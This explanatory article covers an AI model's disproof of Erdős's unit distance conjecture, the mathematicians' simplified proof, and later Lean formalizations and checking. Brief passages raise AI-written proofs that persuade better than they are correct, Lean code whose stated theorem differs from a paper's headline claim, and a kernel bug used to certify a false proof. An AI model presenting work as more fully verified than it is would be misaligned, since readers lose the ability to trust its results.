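Enlarging a field usually raises its root discriminant, but an **unramified extension** leaves it unchanged. In such an extension, no prime ideal of the smaller field acquires a repeated factor and no real embedding becomes complex. For example, Q(√−5) has discriminant −20 and root discriminant √20, about 4.47. Adding i gives an unramified extension that has degree 4 over the rationals and discriminant 400, and the fourth root of 400 is again √20. This tower stops there because the new field has class number 1.

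A tower never stops if its Galois group is infinite. This group consists of the symmetries of the larger fields that leave the base field F unchanged. The model uses only unramified extensions whose Galois groups have order a power of 3. Together, these finite groups form the tower's Galois group, a **pro-3 group** called G here.

One can describe a group by generators, from which all its elements arise, and relations, the equations that the generators satisfy. The group of pairs of numbers modulo 3, for instance, has two generators a and b and three relations: a³ = 1, b³ = 1 and ab = ba. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in 1964 that a finite group of this kind needs many relations. In the form the model uses, a nontrivial pro-3 group with d generators and r relations is infinite whenever

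r ≤ d²/4.

So the proof needs a base field whose group G has many generators and few relations. It starts from the first ℓ primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 3 (7, 13, 19, …). For each such prime p, the field generated by the p-th roots of unity contains one totally real field of degree 3. For p = 7, this cubic field comes from adding 2cos(2π/7) to the rationals. Combining all ℓ cubic fields gives a field M of degree 3^ℓ. M contains other cubic fields too, and the proof uses one of these, F, in which all ℓ primes ramify.

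The primes then ramify as much in F as in M, so M is unramified over F. For ℓ = 2, F has discriminant 91², where 91 = 7 × 13, and M has degree 9 and discriminant 91⁶. Both have root discriminant 91^(2/3), about 20.2. The Galois group of M over F has ℓ−1 generators, so G has at least ℓ−1. Another theorem of Shafarevich limits the number of relations of G to d plus a constant. For large ℓ, this bound is far below d²/4, so the tower is infinite.

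### Making the primes split

The proof needs an infinite tower in which the primes q₁, …, q_t split completely at every level. Each prime ideal that does not ramify has a symmetry called its **Frobenius element**, and the prime splits completely exactly when this symmetry is the identity. Modulo a prime ideal above the original one, the Frobenius element raises numbers to a certain power. For an ordinary odd prime p in Q(i), that power is p. The Frobenius element of 5 sends i to i⁵ = i, so it is the identity and 5 splits. The Frobenius element of 3 sends i to i³ = −i, so 3 does not split.

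The model therefore adds relations that set the Frobenius elements of the chosen primes equal to the identity. This keeps only the part of the field tower in which those primes split. Each of the t primes has three prime ideals above it in the cubic field F, so the model adds 3t relations.

Killing elements carelessly could also remove generators, which would lower the limit d²/4 and might collapse the tower. The model chooses primes whose Frobenius elements lie in the Frattini subgroup of G, which consists of the elements that can be dropped from any set of generators, such as 3 in the integers modulo 9 under addition. Killing these elements adds relations but leaves d unchanged.

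Such primes exist by the Chebotarev density theorem, which guarantees that infinitely many primes split completely in any given finite extension. The model applies the theorem to an extension large enough to ensure that q leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, that q splits completely in F, and that the Frobenius elements above q lie in the Frattini subgroup.

With t equal to about ℓ²/100, the number of relations is at most about d + 3d²/100, plus a constant. This is below d²/4 once d is large, so the tower remains infinite. All its fields stay totally real, because a real embedding that became complex would produce a symmetry of order 2, which cannot occur in a group whose order is a power of 3. This explains the choice of 3, which puzzled the nine mathematicians. The model's response gives the reason only in a brief parenthesis, which says the choice "avoids all dyadic infinite-prime issues".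 Finally, adding i to each field at most doubles the root discriminant.

The last step is to compare 2^t with H. The root discriminant of F is the product of the ℓ starting primes raised to the power 2/3. Its logarithm and log H both grow like ℓ log ℓ, but t grows like ℓ², so t log 2 exceeds log H once ℓ is large enough, which makes γ positive. The table gives estimates of when this happens. They use a bound from Alon and colleagues' proof, in which the class number is at most the absolute value of the discriminant. They also take d to be ℓ−1 and leave out the small constant in the number of relations.

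| ℓ | Split primes t | Relations | Limit d²/4 | t log 2 | log H (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 100 | 400 | 2,500 | 69 | 800 |
| 1,001 | 10,000 | 31,000 | 250,000 | 6,900 | 12,000 |
| 2,001 | 40,000 | 122,000 | 1,000,000 | 27,700 | 25,000 |
| 10,001 | 1,000,000 | 3,010,000 | 25,000,000 | 693,000 | 150,000 |

The relations stay well within the limit in every row, but γ becomes positive only when ℓ is close to 2,000 and the proof uses tens of thousands of split primes.

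### Quoted theorems, new steps and possible errors

The model proved the geometric and pigeonhole steps in its response but took most of the number theory behind the tower from the literature.

| Step | Basis | What a checker had to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of absolute value 1 | Proved in the response | The numbers are distinct, and D does not depend on f |
| Window, averaging and projection | Proved in the response | Each step has length 1 in every coordinate |
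| Packing bound | Proved in the response | B does not depend on f |
| Class-number bound | Minkowski's theorem, with a short derivation | H does not depend on f |
| Base field F | Calculation with a standard discriminant formula | M is unramified over F |
| Infinite tower | Theorems of Shafarevich and of Golod and Shafarevich | F meets their conditions |
| Splitting of the primes | Chebotarev's theorem and a known way of cutting down towers | The killed elements lie in the Frattini subgroup |

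Alon and colleagues see the key novelty in two lemmas, which correspond to the pigeonhole and geometric steps, although the pigeonhole step resembles an earlier argument about class groups. They also count letting the degree go to infinity as new. They do not regard the towers as new, and OpenAI agrees in its announcement that number theorists already knew these tools well. People were surprised that the tools had anything to do with distances in the plane.

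An error in a numerical constant would probably have done little harm. According to the model, any linear bound on the number of relations would work in place of Shafarevich's, because the limit d²/4 is quadratic. A class-number bound with a much worse constant would only require a larger ℓ. But a wrong rate of growth would have broken the proof. For example, if the number of primes that one can force to split grew only in proportion to ℓ, log H would overtake t log 2 and the gain would disappear.

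The proof could also have gone wrong in the order in which it chooses its constants. The model has to fix ℓ first, then the split primes and D, then R, and finally B and δ, all before the degree f grows. If any of these depended on f, δ might shrink to 0 along the tower, and the proof would then give no more unit distances than the conjecture allows. OpenAI's exposition goes through this order in a separate remark.

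The quoted theorems also have conditions that F must meet. For instance, the form of Shafarevich's bound that the model uses requires that F contain no cube roots of unity other than 1. F meets this condition because it is totally real and the other two cube roots are not real. A formal proof must include whatever Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, lacks. The version by the company Logical Intelligence is 33,087 lines long, while the model's response is about three pages. The repository *Erdos90*, by plby, also contains a Lean version of the model's original proof, so neither the citations nor the steps between them contained a fatal error.

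## How did the nine shorten the proof?

Alon and colleagues kept the model's overall plan but removed its most delicate calculation, in which the split primes have to outweigh the class number. The model used each split prime only once, so it needed tens of thousands of them and had to enlarge the base of its tower to make room. The nine used a single split prime and raised it to a high power, an idea Will Sawin had after reading the model's proof. They also built the tower directly over the rational numbers, from extensions whose degrees are powers of 2. Sawin credits Victor Wang with suggesting the switch from powers of 3.

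| | Model's proof | Proof by the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Base of the tower | A cubic field in which ℓ primes ramify | The rational numbers |
| Layers of the tower | Unramified, degrees are powers of 3 | Six odd primes may ramify, degrees are powers of 2 |
| Split primes | About ℓ²/100, each used once | One, used to the power k |
| Source of the split primes | Chebotarev's theorem | A direct check of the prime 101 |
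| Ideals available when L has degree f | 2^(tf) | (k+1)^f |
| What has to be large | ℓ, which also raises the class number | k, which leaves the fields unchanged |
| Window radius R | Large enough to protect the gain | Any R from 2 upwards |
| Exponent | 1+δ, with no value for δ | About 1 + 6.24 × 10^(−38) |

Both versions use the same pigeonhole, averaging and packing steps, though with different constants.

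### One prime to a high power

In the model's proof, each conjugate pair of prime ideals P and c(P) gives two choices, P or c(P). The nine also allow mixtures of the two. They fix a power k and take the products P^a · c(P)^(k−a) for a from 0 to k, which gives k+1 choices per pair.

For example, take the prime 5 in Q(i) with k = 2. The three ideals consist of the multiples of (2−i)², of (2−i)(2+i) = 5, and of (2+i)². Dividing each generator by the first one, and then dividing the result by its own conjugate, gives

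1, (−7+24i)/25 and (−527−336i)/625.

All three have absolute value 1, and they have the common denominator 5⁴ = 625.

Lemma 2.2 of the companion paper is the general form of this count. Suppose that K contains s conjugate pairs of prime ideals, and assign a power k_j to the j-th pair. Then K contains at least

(k₁+1)(k₂+1)⋯(k_s+1) / h(K)

numbers of absolute value 1 with a common denominator D, where h(K) is the class number. D depends only on the ordinary primes below these ideals and on the powers. If every power is 1 and there are tf pairs, the bound becomes 2^(tf)/h(K), which is the model's count.

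High powers are of little use in Q(i), where a split prime has only one conjugate pair of prime ideals and k = 9 yields just 10 ideals. But in a field K = L(i) where L has degree 10, a completely split prime has 10 conjugate pairs. The exponent a can differ from pair to pair, so k = 9 yields 10^10 ideals. The common denominator is p^18 in both fields.

The number k+1 therefore serves the same purpose as 2^t in the model's proof. To increase t, the model has to impose more splitting conditions on the tower, which requires more ramified primes in the base field and so raises the class number. Increasing k does not change the tower, so the nine can fix the fields first and then choose k as large as they need.

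### Why a huge denominator does no harm

A large k makes the denominator D enormous, because D = p^(2k) for a single split prime p. Lemma 2.1 shows that the gain from k has to outweigh only the class number, not D. The argument would fail if the gain had to outweigh both.

The lemma concerns a lattice in a space with f complex coordinates. It assumes that projection to one of the coordinates keeps distinct lattice points distinct, and that every nonzero lattice vector has some coordinate of absolute value at least 1/D. Two further numbers describe the lattice:

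- u measures the supply of unit steps. The lattice has at least u^f vectors whose coordinates all have absolute value 1. (In this section, u is no longer one of the numbers α/c(α).)
- v measures how sparse the lattice is. The volume of one lattice cell is at most (v/D²)^f.

As in the model's proof, the planar set comes from taking the points of a shifted lattice that lie in a product of discs of radius R and projecting them to one coordinate. The nine simplify the estimate of how many unit-distance pairs have both points in this product. The model calculated the overlap of two discs and chose R large enough to keep the loss small. The nine instead count only pairs that start from a point in the product of smaller discs of radius R−1. A unit step moves each coordinate by exactly 1, so it keeps such a point within the discs of radius R.

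Some shift of the lattice has at least (π(R−1)²D²/v)^f points in the smaller window. When R is at least 2, R−1 is at least R/2. Multiplying by the u^f possible steps then gives at least

(πuR²D² / 4v)^f

ordered pairs of points at distance 1. With similar rounding, the packing bound shows that the whole set has at most (9R²D²)^f points.

Both expressions contain R²D², so this factor cancels when we compare them. The first is larger than the second exactly when πu/4v is greater than 9, or

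u > 36v/π.

If u is above this threshold, and u, v and D stay fixed while f grows, then the logarithm of the number of pairs divided by the logarithm of the number of points stays above a fixed number greater than 1, which disproves the conjecture. Counting each pair twice makes no difference in the limit.

The threshold does not contain D because a finer lattice increases the number of points and the number of pairs in the same proportion. D affects only the size of the final exponent. The nine point this out in a remark because their method cannot make u large compared with D.

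The estimate is crude. For R = 2, the smaller disc has a quarter of the area of the larger one, so with 100 coordinates the smaller window has only 4^(−100) of the volume. The model's proof would have needed a larger ℓ to absorb such a loss, but the nine can make up for any loss of this kind by raising k.

### A tower over the rational numbers

The nine still need infinitely many totally real fields in which one prime splits completely and the root discriminant stays bounded. They choose a finite set T of odd primes and consider all totally real extensions of the rationals that have power-of-2 degree, arise from a pro-2 group, and ramify only at primes in T.

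The layers of the nine's tower may ramify further as it rises, unlike the model's, but the root discriminant stays bounded. In such an extension, each repeated factor of an odd prime p occurs a power of 2 times, and p does not divide a power of 2. Number theorists call this tame ramification. It contributes a factor of less than p to the root discriminant, however high the tower goes.

The model's choice of 3 automatically kept its fields totally real. In a tower built with powers of 2, a real embedding can become complex. The nine therefore define their tower to include only totally real fields, and the theorem they cite for the number of relations already accounts for this condition.

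Their example uses T = {3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17}. The first layer of the tower consists of all the suitable square roots:

L_T = Q(√5, √13, √17, √21, √33).

The products 21 = 3 × 7 and 33 = 3 × 11 appear because adding √3, √7 or √11 alone would make the prime 2 ramify, and 2 is not in T. Six primes therefore give five independent square roots, and the tower's Galois group has d = 5 generators. Without any splitting condition, the group has at most 5 relations.

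The nine now require 101 to split completely throughout the tower, which adds one relation. As in the model's proof, the new relation must not remove a generator, and it won't if 101 already splits in L_T. 101 must also split when we add i. An odd prime p that does not divide a splits in Q(√a) exactly when some square leaves the same remainder as a on division by p, so six short calculations are enough to check both conditions.

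| Number needed | A square with that remainder |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45² = 2,025 = 20 × 101 + 5 |
| 13 | 35² = 1,225 = 12 × 101 + 13 |
| 17 | 44² = 1,936 = 19 × 101 + 17 |
| 21 | 18² = 324 = 3 × 101 + 21 |
| 33 | 29² = 841 = 8 × 101 + 33 |
| −1 | 10² = 100 = 101 − 1 |

No smaller prime passes all six tests. The group therefore has 5 generators and at most 6 relations. The tower is infinite by the Golod–Shafarevich theorem, because 6 is less than d²/4 = 6.25, where d = 5 is the number of generators.

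The margin is narrow, because one more split prime could bring the number of relations to 7, and the test would then fail. It would also fail if T contained only its first five primes, which give 4 generators and up to 5 relations, since the limit would be 4. Larger sets leave much more room. For example, eleven ramified primes, at least one of which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, give 10 generators and a limit of 25, which is enough for 15 split primes.

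Square roots alone would not prove the theorem, because the root discriminant grows as more of them are added. On What's new, Tao describes a later construction that uses only fields generated by square roots and avoids the tower theorems. It gives more unit distances than Erdős's grid, but its exponent, 1 + c/log log log n, still falls to 1 as n grows, so it does not refute the weaker form of the conjecture.

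### An exponent barely above 1

Everything in the example is explicit, so the nine could compute an exponent. The product r of 2 and the six primes in T is 510,510, which is an upper bound for the root discriminant of every field K = L(i) in the tower. For comparison, L_T has root discriminant √255,255, about 505.

The class number of K is at most the absolute value of its discriminant, so it is at most r^(2f). The nine thank ChatGPT for help in finding a convenient reference for this bound, and add that several standard arguments would give a similar one. Lemma 2.2 then gives u = (k+1)/r², and the volume of a lattice cell gives v = r/2. The condition u > 36v/π becomes

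k + 1 > 18r³/π.

Two of the three factors of r come from the class number, and the third comes from the sparseness of the lattice. The right-hand side is about 7.62 × 10^17. The nine take the smallest k that satisfies the condition, so the denominator D = 101^(2k) has about 3 × 10^18 digits.

With R = 2, the exponent is

1 + log(πu/36v) / log(36D²).

The numerator is the logarithm of the ratio of k+1 to its threshold. Because the nine chose the smallest possible k, k+1 exceeds its threshold of about 7.62 × 10^17 by only about 0.67, so the logarithm is about 8.8 × 10^(−19). The denominator is about 4k log 101, or 1.4 × 10^19. The quotient is 6.24 × 10^(−38).

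The exponent is this close to 1 in large part because of the choice of k. If k+1 is c times the threshold, the numerator becomes log c and the denominator grows by a factor of about c. The ratio (log c)/c is largest when c = e, about 2.718. With this choice and the same fields and prime, the exponent is about 1 + 2.6 × 10^(−20), which is more than 10^17 times as far above 1 as before.

| k+1 compared with the threshold | Exponent minus 1 |
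|---|---|
| Just above it | 6.24 × 10^(−38) |
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^(−20) |
| e times | 2.6 × 10^(−20) |
| 10 times | 1.6 × 10^(−20) |

The nine did not need this improvement, since any fixed exponent above 1 disproves the conjecture. Raising the exponent far beyond 1 + 10^(−20) requires changing the method. A single prime p supplies the necessary choices but makes the denominator very large, because k+1 choices per pair require a denominator of p^(2k). Sawin reached an exponent of 1.014 in a separate paper by sharpening every step.

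### Infinitely many split primes

The nine call the model's route "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. The model had to make ℓ large enough for the split primes to outweigh the class number. By Proposition 2.3 of the companion paper, a single tower of totally real fields with bounded root discriminant can have infinitely many completely split primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, so this step is unnecessary even in a proof that uses many primes once each.

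This seems to conflict with the limit of d²/4 relations. In the example with 101, the limit left room for only one split prime. But that form of the Golod–Shafarevich theorem treats all relations as equally damaging. A finer form gives each relation a weight according to its depth, which measures how far down it lies in a standard sequence of ever smaller subgroups. Elements of the Frattini subgroup have depth at least 2. The group is infinite if, for some x between 0 and 1, the quantity

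1 − dx + (the sum of x^m over all relations, where m is the relation's depth)

is negative.

With d = 5, five relations of depth 2, and x = 1/2, the quantity is 1 − 2.5 + 1.25 = −0.25. Adding infinitely many relations, one at each depth from 4 upward, increases it by 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/8. The quantity rises only to −0.125, so the group is still infinite.

Primes with deep Frobenius elements are easy to find. By Chebotarev's theorem, some prime splits completely in a high layer of the tower. Its Frobenius element is trivial in that layer and therefore lies deep in the group. Requiring this prime to split in all higher layers adds a relation of small weight. One can then repeat the step further up the tower. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had developed this method of cutting towers. The nine adapt it by adding i to the field each time they apply Chebotarev's theorem, which ensures the remainder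 of 1. The model used a weaker version that cuts only at one fixed depth.

Such a tower lets one fix the six ramified primes and then take as many split primes as needed. For r = 510,510, 60 split primes, each used once, are enough, because 2^60 is about 1.15 × 10^18, which exceeds the threshold of 7.62 × 10^17.

### What became shorter

The proof by the nine takes up about four pages, including their explanation of the ideas. OpenAI's exposition of the model's proof runs to about eight, followed by an appendix of definitions and references. The model's own response is only about three pages, so the new proof is not shorter than what the model first wrote, but it leaves a reader with less to verify. It drops the cubic fields and the calculation of their discriminants, along with the comparison of growth rates and the choice of a window to match it. For the main theorem, it replaces the appeal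 to Chebotarev's theorem with a check that 101 splits. It still depends on the theorems of Shafarevich and of Golod and Shafarevich, which the nine cite without proving.

None of these changes corrects a mistake. Alon and colleagues describe the model's argument as "slightly more difficult" than theirs, and they report no gap in it. In the same paper, Thomas Bloom writes that the original proof was valid and that researchers at OpenAI and the other mathematicians "significantly improved" it. He sees this as evidence that people still have a vital role in digesting proofs and exploring their consequences.

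Arul Shankar was more complimentary about the text than Bloom, calling it "a clean execution of a very beautiful idea" and "quite well written up". The two views are compatible, because a clear and correct proof can still be longer than necessary. Some of the credit for the writing also belongs to the people who used Codex to revise the draft before the nine received it. The model's unedited response is much denser. For example, it constructs the base field in a few sentences, whereas OpenAI later devoted a proposition and a page of background to the construction.

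The new version is also more general, which is useful because the powers can now differ from one prime ideal to another. Sawin used this in the paper that raised the exponent to 1.014, where small primes can have higher powers than large ones. Lemma 2.2 also applies to any number field that complex conjugation maps to itself, but the nine note that in practice it is useful only for CM fields. In other fields that are not totally real, infinitely many numbers can have absolute value 1 in one embedding, with nothing to control their size in the others.

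## What did computer checking add to expert reading?

On 20 May, the only evidence for the disproof came from people who had read it. The argument was short, the deepest theorems it used dated from the 1960s, and specialists such as Litt were quickly convinced. In the paper by Alon and colleagues, Victor Wang remarks that people might have been less willing to check a longer argument, which suggests how much depended on its length. He adds that it will be interesting to see how formalization progresses alongside AI.

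Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. Long proofs are much less of a problem for a computer than for a human reader. Lean separates the statement of a theorem from its proof. A relatively small program called the kernel checks that the proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If the proof has a gap, the author has to mark it with the word "sorry", which Lean reports.

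Nobody had a Lean proof on the day of the announcement, but three efforts followed within about five weeks. The company Logical Intelligence used its AI system Aleph Prover, Kim Morrison formalized a one-page argument by the mathematician Levent Alpöge, and Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete proof.

| | Aleph Prover | Alpöge's argument | Alexeev's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | 28 May | 11 June | 26 June |
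| Result | The counterexample, if two older theorems hold | More than n^(1+C/log log n) pairs, for every C | The counterexample |
| Golod–Shafarevich theorem | Assumed | Not needed | Not assumed |
| Shafarevich's relation bound | Assumed | Not needed | Not assumed |
| Chebotarev's theorem | Not assumed | Not needed | Not assumed |

### A conditional proof after eight days

The first formal proof, announced in Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026), shows that the counterexample exists if two theorems about groups and number fields are true. Aleph Prover wrote the code in two rounds, with a human review of a small part in between.

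One of the assumed theorems is the Golod–Shafarevich inequality, in the form d² < 4r for a nontrivial finite group of prime-power order with d generators and r relations.

The other is Shafarevich's bound on the relations of an unramified tower. Let F be a number field with r₁ real embeddings and r₂ pairs of complex ones, and p an odd prime. The Galois group of the tower has at most d + r₁ + r₂ − 1 relations, or one more if F contains a p-th root of unity other than 1. The model's base field has degree 3 and only real embeddings, so the bound is d + 2. The restriction to odd p suggests that Aleph Prover followed the model's tower rather than the nine mathematicians' version, which uses powers of 2.

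Aleph Prover started with about 30 assumed results, of which two remained. Chebotarev's theorem is not one of the two, so the code or one of its libraries must prove whatever the argument needs from it. The system itself found some of the missing results in PrimeNumberTheoremAnd, a public Lean project, and suggested reusing them.

This conditional proof was still useful because it covered the new steps of the argument, which only a few people had read. It left unproved two theorems that had been in textbooks for decades. The risk was that the code misstated those theorems. After the first round, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who helps maintain Mathlib, found that it had, and Aleph Prover corrected the errors in the second round.

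Logical Intelligence does not describe the errors, but a small slip can make an assumption false. Suppose the word "nontrivial" were missing from the Golod–Shafarevich inequality. The group with one element has no generators and no relations, so for that group the inequality would become 0 < 0. Anything can be proved from a false assumption, so Lean would accept proofs of both the unit distance conjecture and its negation.

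### A complete proof in 1.2 million lines

Shafarevich's bound was the harder assumption to remove because it depends on global class field theory, a large body of number theory that dates from the early 20th century. Buzzard discussed the problem in July in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a post on the Xena Project, a blog about Lean. In extracts that skybrian posted on the forum Tildes, Buzzard puts the missing proof at more than 100 pages. In 2025, formalizing the global theory had seemed a fantasy to him. One of his doctoral students had nearly finished the local theory, a separate and easier part.

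On 26 June, Alexeev announced on Lean's discussion forum that he had steered OpenAI's model Sol to a complete formalization that assumed only the axioms of mathematics. Sol had written 1.2 million lines in three weeks, about 36 times the length of Aleph Prover's code. Mathlib, which took nine years to write, has 2.3 million lines. Buzzard ran the code in a sandbox, because Lean programs can execute arbitrary commands, and found that it proved hard theorems of global class field theory.

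This is probably the code in plby's Erdos90 repository, which contains a formal proof of OpenAI's counterexample and links to a thread on the same forum. The README doesn't name an author or list the axioms used. It describes one of the repository's two directories as "the original proof from the model". That could mean a formal version of the argument from May, or the Lean code as the AI first wrote it. In the second case, the code might prove the theorem in a different way.

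The other directory holds a slightly modified submission to lean-eval, a public collection of theorems stated in Lean for others to prove. Morrison had contributed the formal statement in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*. Proving it requires a single δ > 0 and arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit-distance pairs, which is the full disproof.

The lean-eval page lists the problem as "Not yet solved", but the page is undated and the listing may be older than Alexeev's announcement. The README does not state whether lean-eval accepted the submission. Buzzard ran Alexeev's code himself, which is better evidence that a complete formal proof exists.

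### Alpöge's one-page argument

Alpöge gave up the fixed gain in return for a much easier proof. He uses fields made entirely from square roots,

K = Q(i, √q₀, …, √q_(g−1)),

where the q's are the first g primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. K has degree 2^(g+1).

There is no need to force primes to split in these fields, because every symmetry of K, including the Frobenius elements, has order 1 or 2. An unramified prime therefore factors into at least half as many prime ideals as the degree allows. For example, in the degree-8 field Q(i, √3, √7), the prime 5 factors into four prime ideals, or two conjugate pairs. In general, each prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 gives at least 2^(g−1) conjugate pairs. The first t such primes give at least 2^(t·2^(g−1)) ideals, and the pigeonhole principle then works much as it did for the model.

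The drawback is that the root discriminant grows with g. The logarithm of the class number can be of order 2^g · g log g, so t has to grow faster than g log g. For suitable g and t, the construction gives about n^(1+c/log t) unit-distance pairs for some constant c, while log log n is roughly proportional to g. Under Erdős's sharper bound, the exponent is at most 1 + C/log log n. For any given C, the construction therefore exceeds this bound when g is a large enough multiple of C log t, and t can still be large enough to outweigh the class number.

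Morrison's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* (2026) formalizes the theorem that for every C > 0 and every N, some set of n ≥ N points has more than n^(1+C/log log n) unit-distance pairs. Erdős's bound therefore fails for every constant C.

The theorem does not refute the weaker conjecture that u(n) is at most n^(1+o(1)), because as the sets grow, t must grow with them, and c/log t falls to 0. If g is about as large as the class number permits, the gain in the exponent is of order 1/log log log n, as in the square-root construction that Tao describes on his blog.

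Three AI systems, Anthropic's Claude, Harmonic's Aristotle and OpenAI's Codex, wrote the code in one working day, all directed from a single Claude session. The proof uses neither the tower theorems nor Chebotarev's theorem. Its only input from analysis is a form of the prime number theorem already proved in PrimeNumberTheoremAnd.

A phrase such as "checked in Lean" can hide the difference between the two theorems. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 90*, another formal version of the problem, asks whether u(n) = n^(1+O(1/log log n)). Alpöge's theorem is enough to show that the answer is no, but it would not solve the lean-eval problem, which requires a fixed δ.

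### What a reader still has to trust

A reader can rely on a formal proof without reading it, but needs to read the statement it proves. Morrison's *erdos-unit-distance-comparator* (2026) puts that statement in a short separate file, Challenge.lean, which defines the number of unit-distance pairs and states Alpöge's theorem, using only definitions from Mathlib. A tool called comparator then rebuilds the full proof in a sandbox, confirms that it proves this exact statement, checks which axioms it uses and runs it through the kernel again. Logical Intelligence used the same tool with two independent kernels.

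The most obvious way to misstate the unit distance problem is to use the wrong definition of distance. Morrison's notes for lean-eval specify the Euclidean metric and rule out the "product sup-metric", under which the distance between two points is the larger of their horizontal and vertical separations. The theorem is trivial under that metric. If half of the n points lie on the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1) and the other half on the segment from (1, 0) to (1, 1), every point on one segment is exactly one unit from every point on the other, which gives n²/4 unit-distance pairs. A proof of this version would compile but would not address Erdős's problem.

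Lean does not check the text around the code either. The same notes attribute a related 1997 conjecture to Erdős and Falconer, whereas OpenAI's paper attributes it to Erdős and Fishburn.

The axioms are less of a worry. Morrison's proof uses only Lean's three standard ones: the axiom of choice, a rule that treats logically equivalent statements as equal, and a rule for identifying objects that are equivalent under a given relation. Mathematicians use all three routinely. An assumed theorem, like the two in Aleph Prover's code, is in effect another axiom, and someone has to compare it with the literature.

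The checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, which the security company used to get Lean to accept a very short, invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Morrison's code ran on a release candidate of version 4.31, which predates the fix. There is no sign that any of the unit distance proofs exploited the bug, and anyone can rerun them on a corrected version, which is much easier than repeating the work of nine human readers.

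### Buzzard's doubts and the case for expert reading

Buzzard was not satisfied with the signed comments that accompanied OpenAI's announcement. In July he wrote on Xena that they came from mathematicians "many of whom I knew and a few of whom I trusted". Nine years earlier he had stopped trusting many of his colleagues on technical details, which led him to Lean. His first question about the disproof was whether anyone had formalized it.

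Buzzard's own experience that month supports his view. He had asked two AI systems to write an exposition of some classic papers, and when he read it he missed a false claim. A formalization tool then found an explicit counterexample. A few days later, according to skybrian's extracts, a correspondent sent him a 12-page document by Sol that answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a Lean proof. Four hours later he had one, 1,076 lines long, and he needed less than five minutes to confirm that it stated the right theorem and compiled. The case was favourable because the statement used only concepts already in Mathlib.

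Buzzard accepts the nine mathematicians' verdict and treats the conjecture as disproved from 20 May. He objects to relying on testimony in place of a check that anyone can repeat. This objection is stronger for AI-written proofs, which may be better at convincing people than at being correct, as Melanie Matchett Wood warns in the companion paper.

But the expert readers reached the right answer before any formal proof existed. Sawin also saw that one split prime could replace tens of thousands, and the group connected the argument with earlier work on class groups. A successful run of Lean does neither, and it can certify an unnecessarily complicated proof without anyone learning that a simpler one exists. Even Aleph Prover's code needed expert readers, because the kernel could not detect that the theorems the code assumed were misstated.

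One correct verdict on a short proof is weak evidence of how often expert readers make mistakes. The later formal proofs confirmed the result more firmly than nine more expert readers could have, because they didn't rely on a person to check each step patiently. They were probably more useful as a test of the method than as reassurance about this theorem, which several specialists had already understood well enough to improve.

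### Could nine readers check every proof?

Five months after the unit distance announcement, OpenAI released far more mathematics than a group of nine mathematicians could read. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Nine readers for each manuscript would mean 6,498 readings, or about 26 years of work at one working day per reading. Many fields may not even have nine suitable readers. Litt remarks in the companion paper that very few people work in his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry. The problem is older than AI. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) uses the term "trust bottleneck" for the fact that no researcher can personally verify every result.

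OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 14 more papers that had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for research at this level. In total, 17 of 722 papers, a little over 2%, had needed withdrawal or repair after four days in which people could have read only a fraction of the material.

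The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code. About 45% of the release did, as Buzzard reports in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), but for around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did. In mid-November, nobody had yet systematically compared the formal statements with the papers, though Buzzard expected the statements to pass.

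OpenAI chose a different procedure from the one it used in May. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes a public repository with rules for revising and citing the papers, developed with advice from a group at the Institute for Advanced Study. Much of the outside checking therefore takes place after publication.

Formal proofs have also become much quicker to produce. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to formalize their own results. The complete formalization of the unit distance proof appeared 37 days after the announcement. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that when Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, he published a four-page paper and 17 million lines of Lean on the same day.

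In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but are deeply concerned by calls to do it as quickly as possible. They write that doing it poorly would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

Having nine experts read a proof can therefore make sense only for a few results that many people care about, particularly when the readers want to understand and improve the argument. For other proofs, it is more realistic to have experts read the formal statements and a computer check the steps.

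How much work computer checking saves depends on the subject, because people still have to check the statement and its definitions. The unit distance theorem takes only a few lines to state, because Mathlib already defines the plane, distance and finite sets. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, and the definitions needed just to state that theorem take about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Axiom's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

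## What did Alon, Bloom and Wood say in support, and with what reservations?

Readers in May depended on the signed comments in the companion paper to judge how much the result mattered, because a formal proof can confirm only that the conjecture is false. Alon praised the result almost without qualification. Bloom praised it too, but explained why a proof of the conjecture would have surprised him more. Wood spent most of her comment on what people should not conclude from the result.

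### Alon's praise and what he did next

In the paper by Alon and colleagues, Alon calls the unit distance problem arguably the best known in discrete geometry. He cites a 2005 reference book by Peter Brass, William Moser and János Pach that describes it in similar terms, so the judgement long predates the AI result. He also says the problem is more than a recreation, because it has close links to number theory and algebraic geometry.

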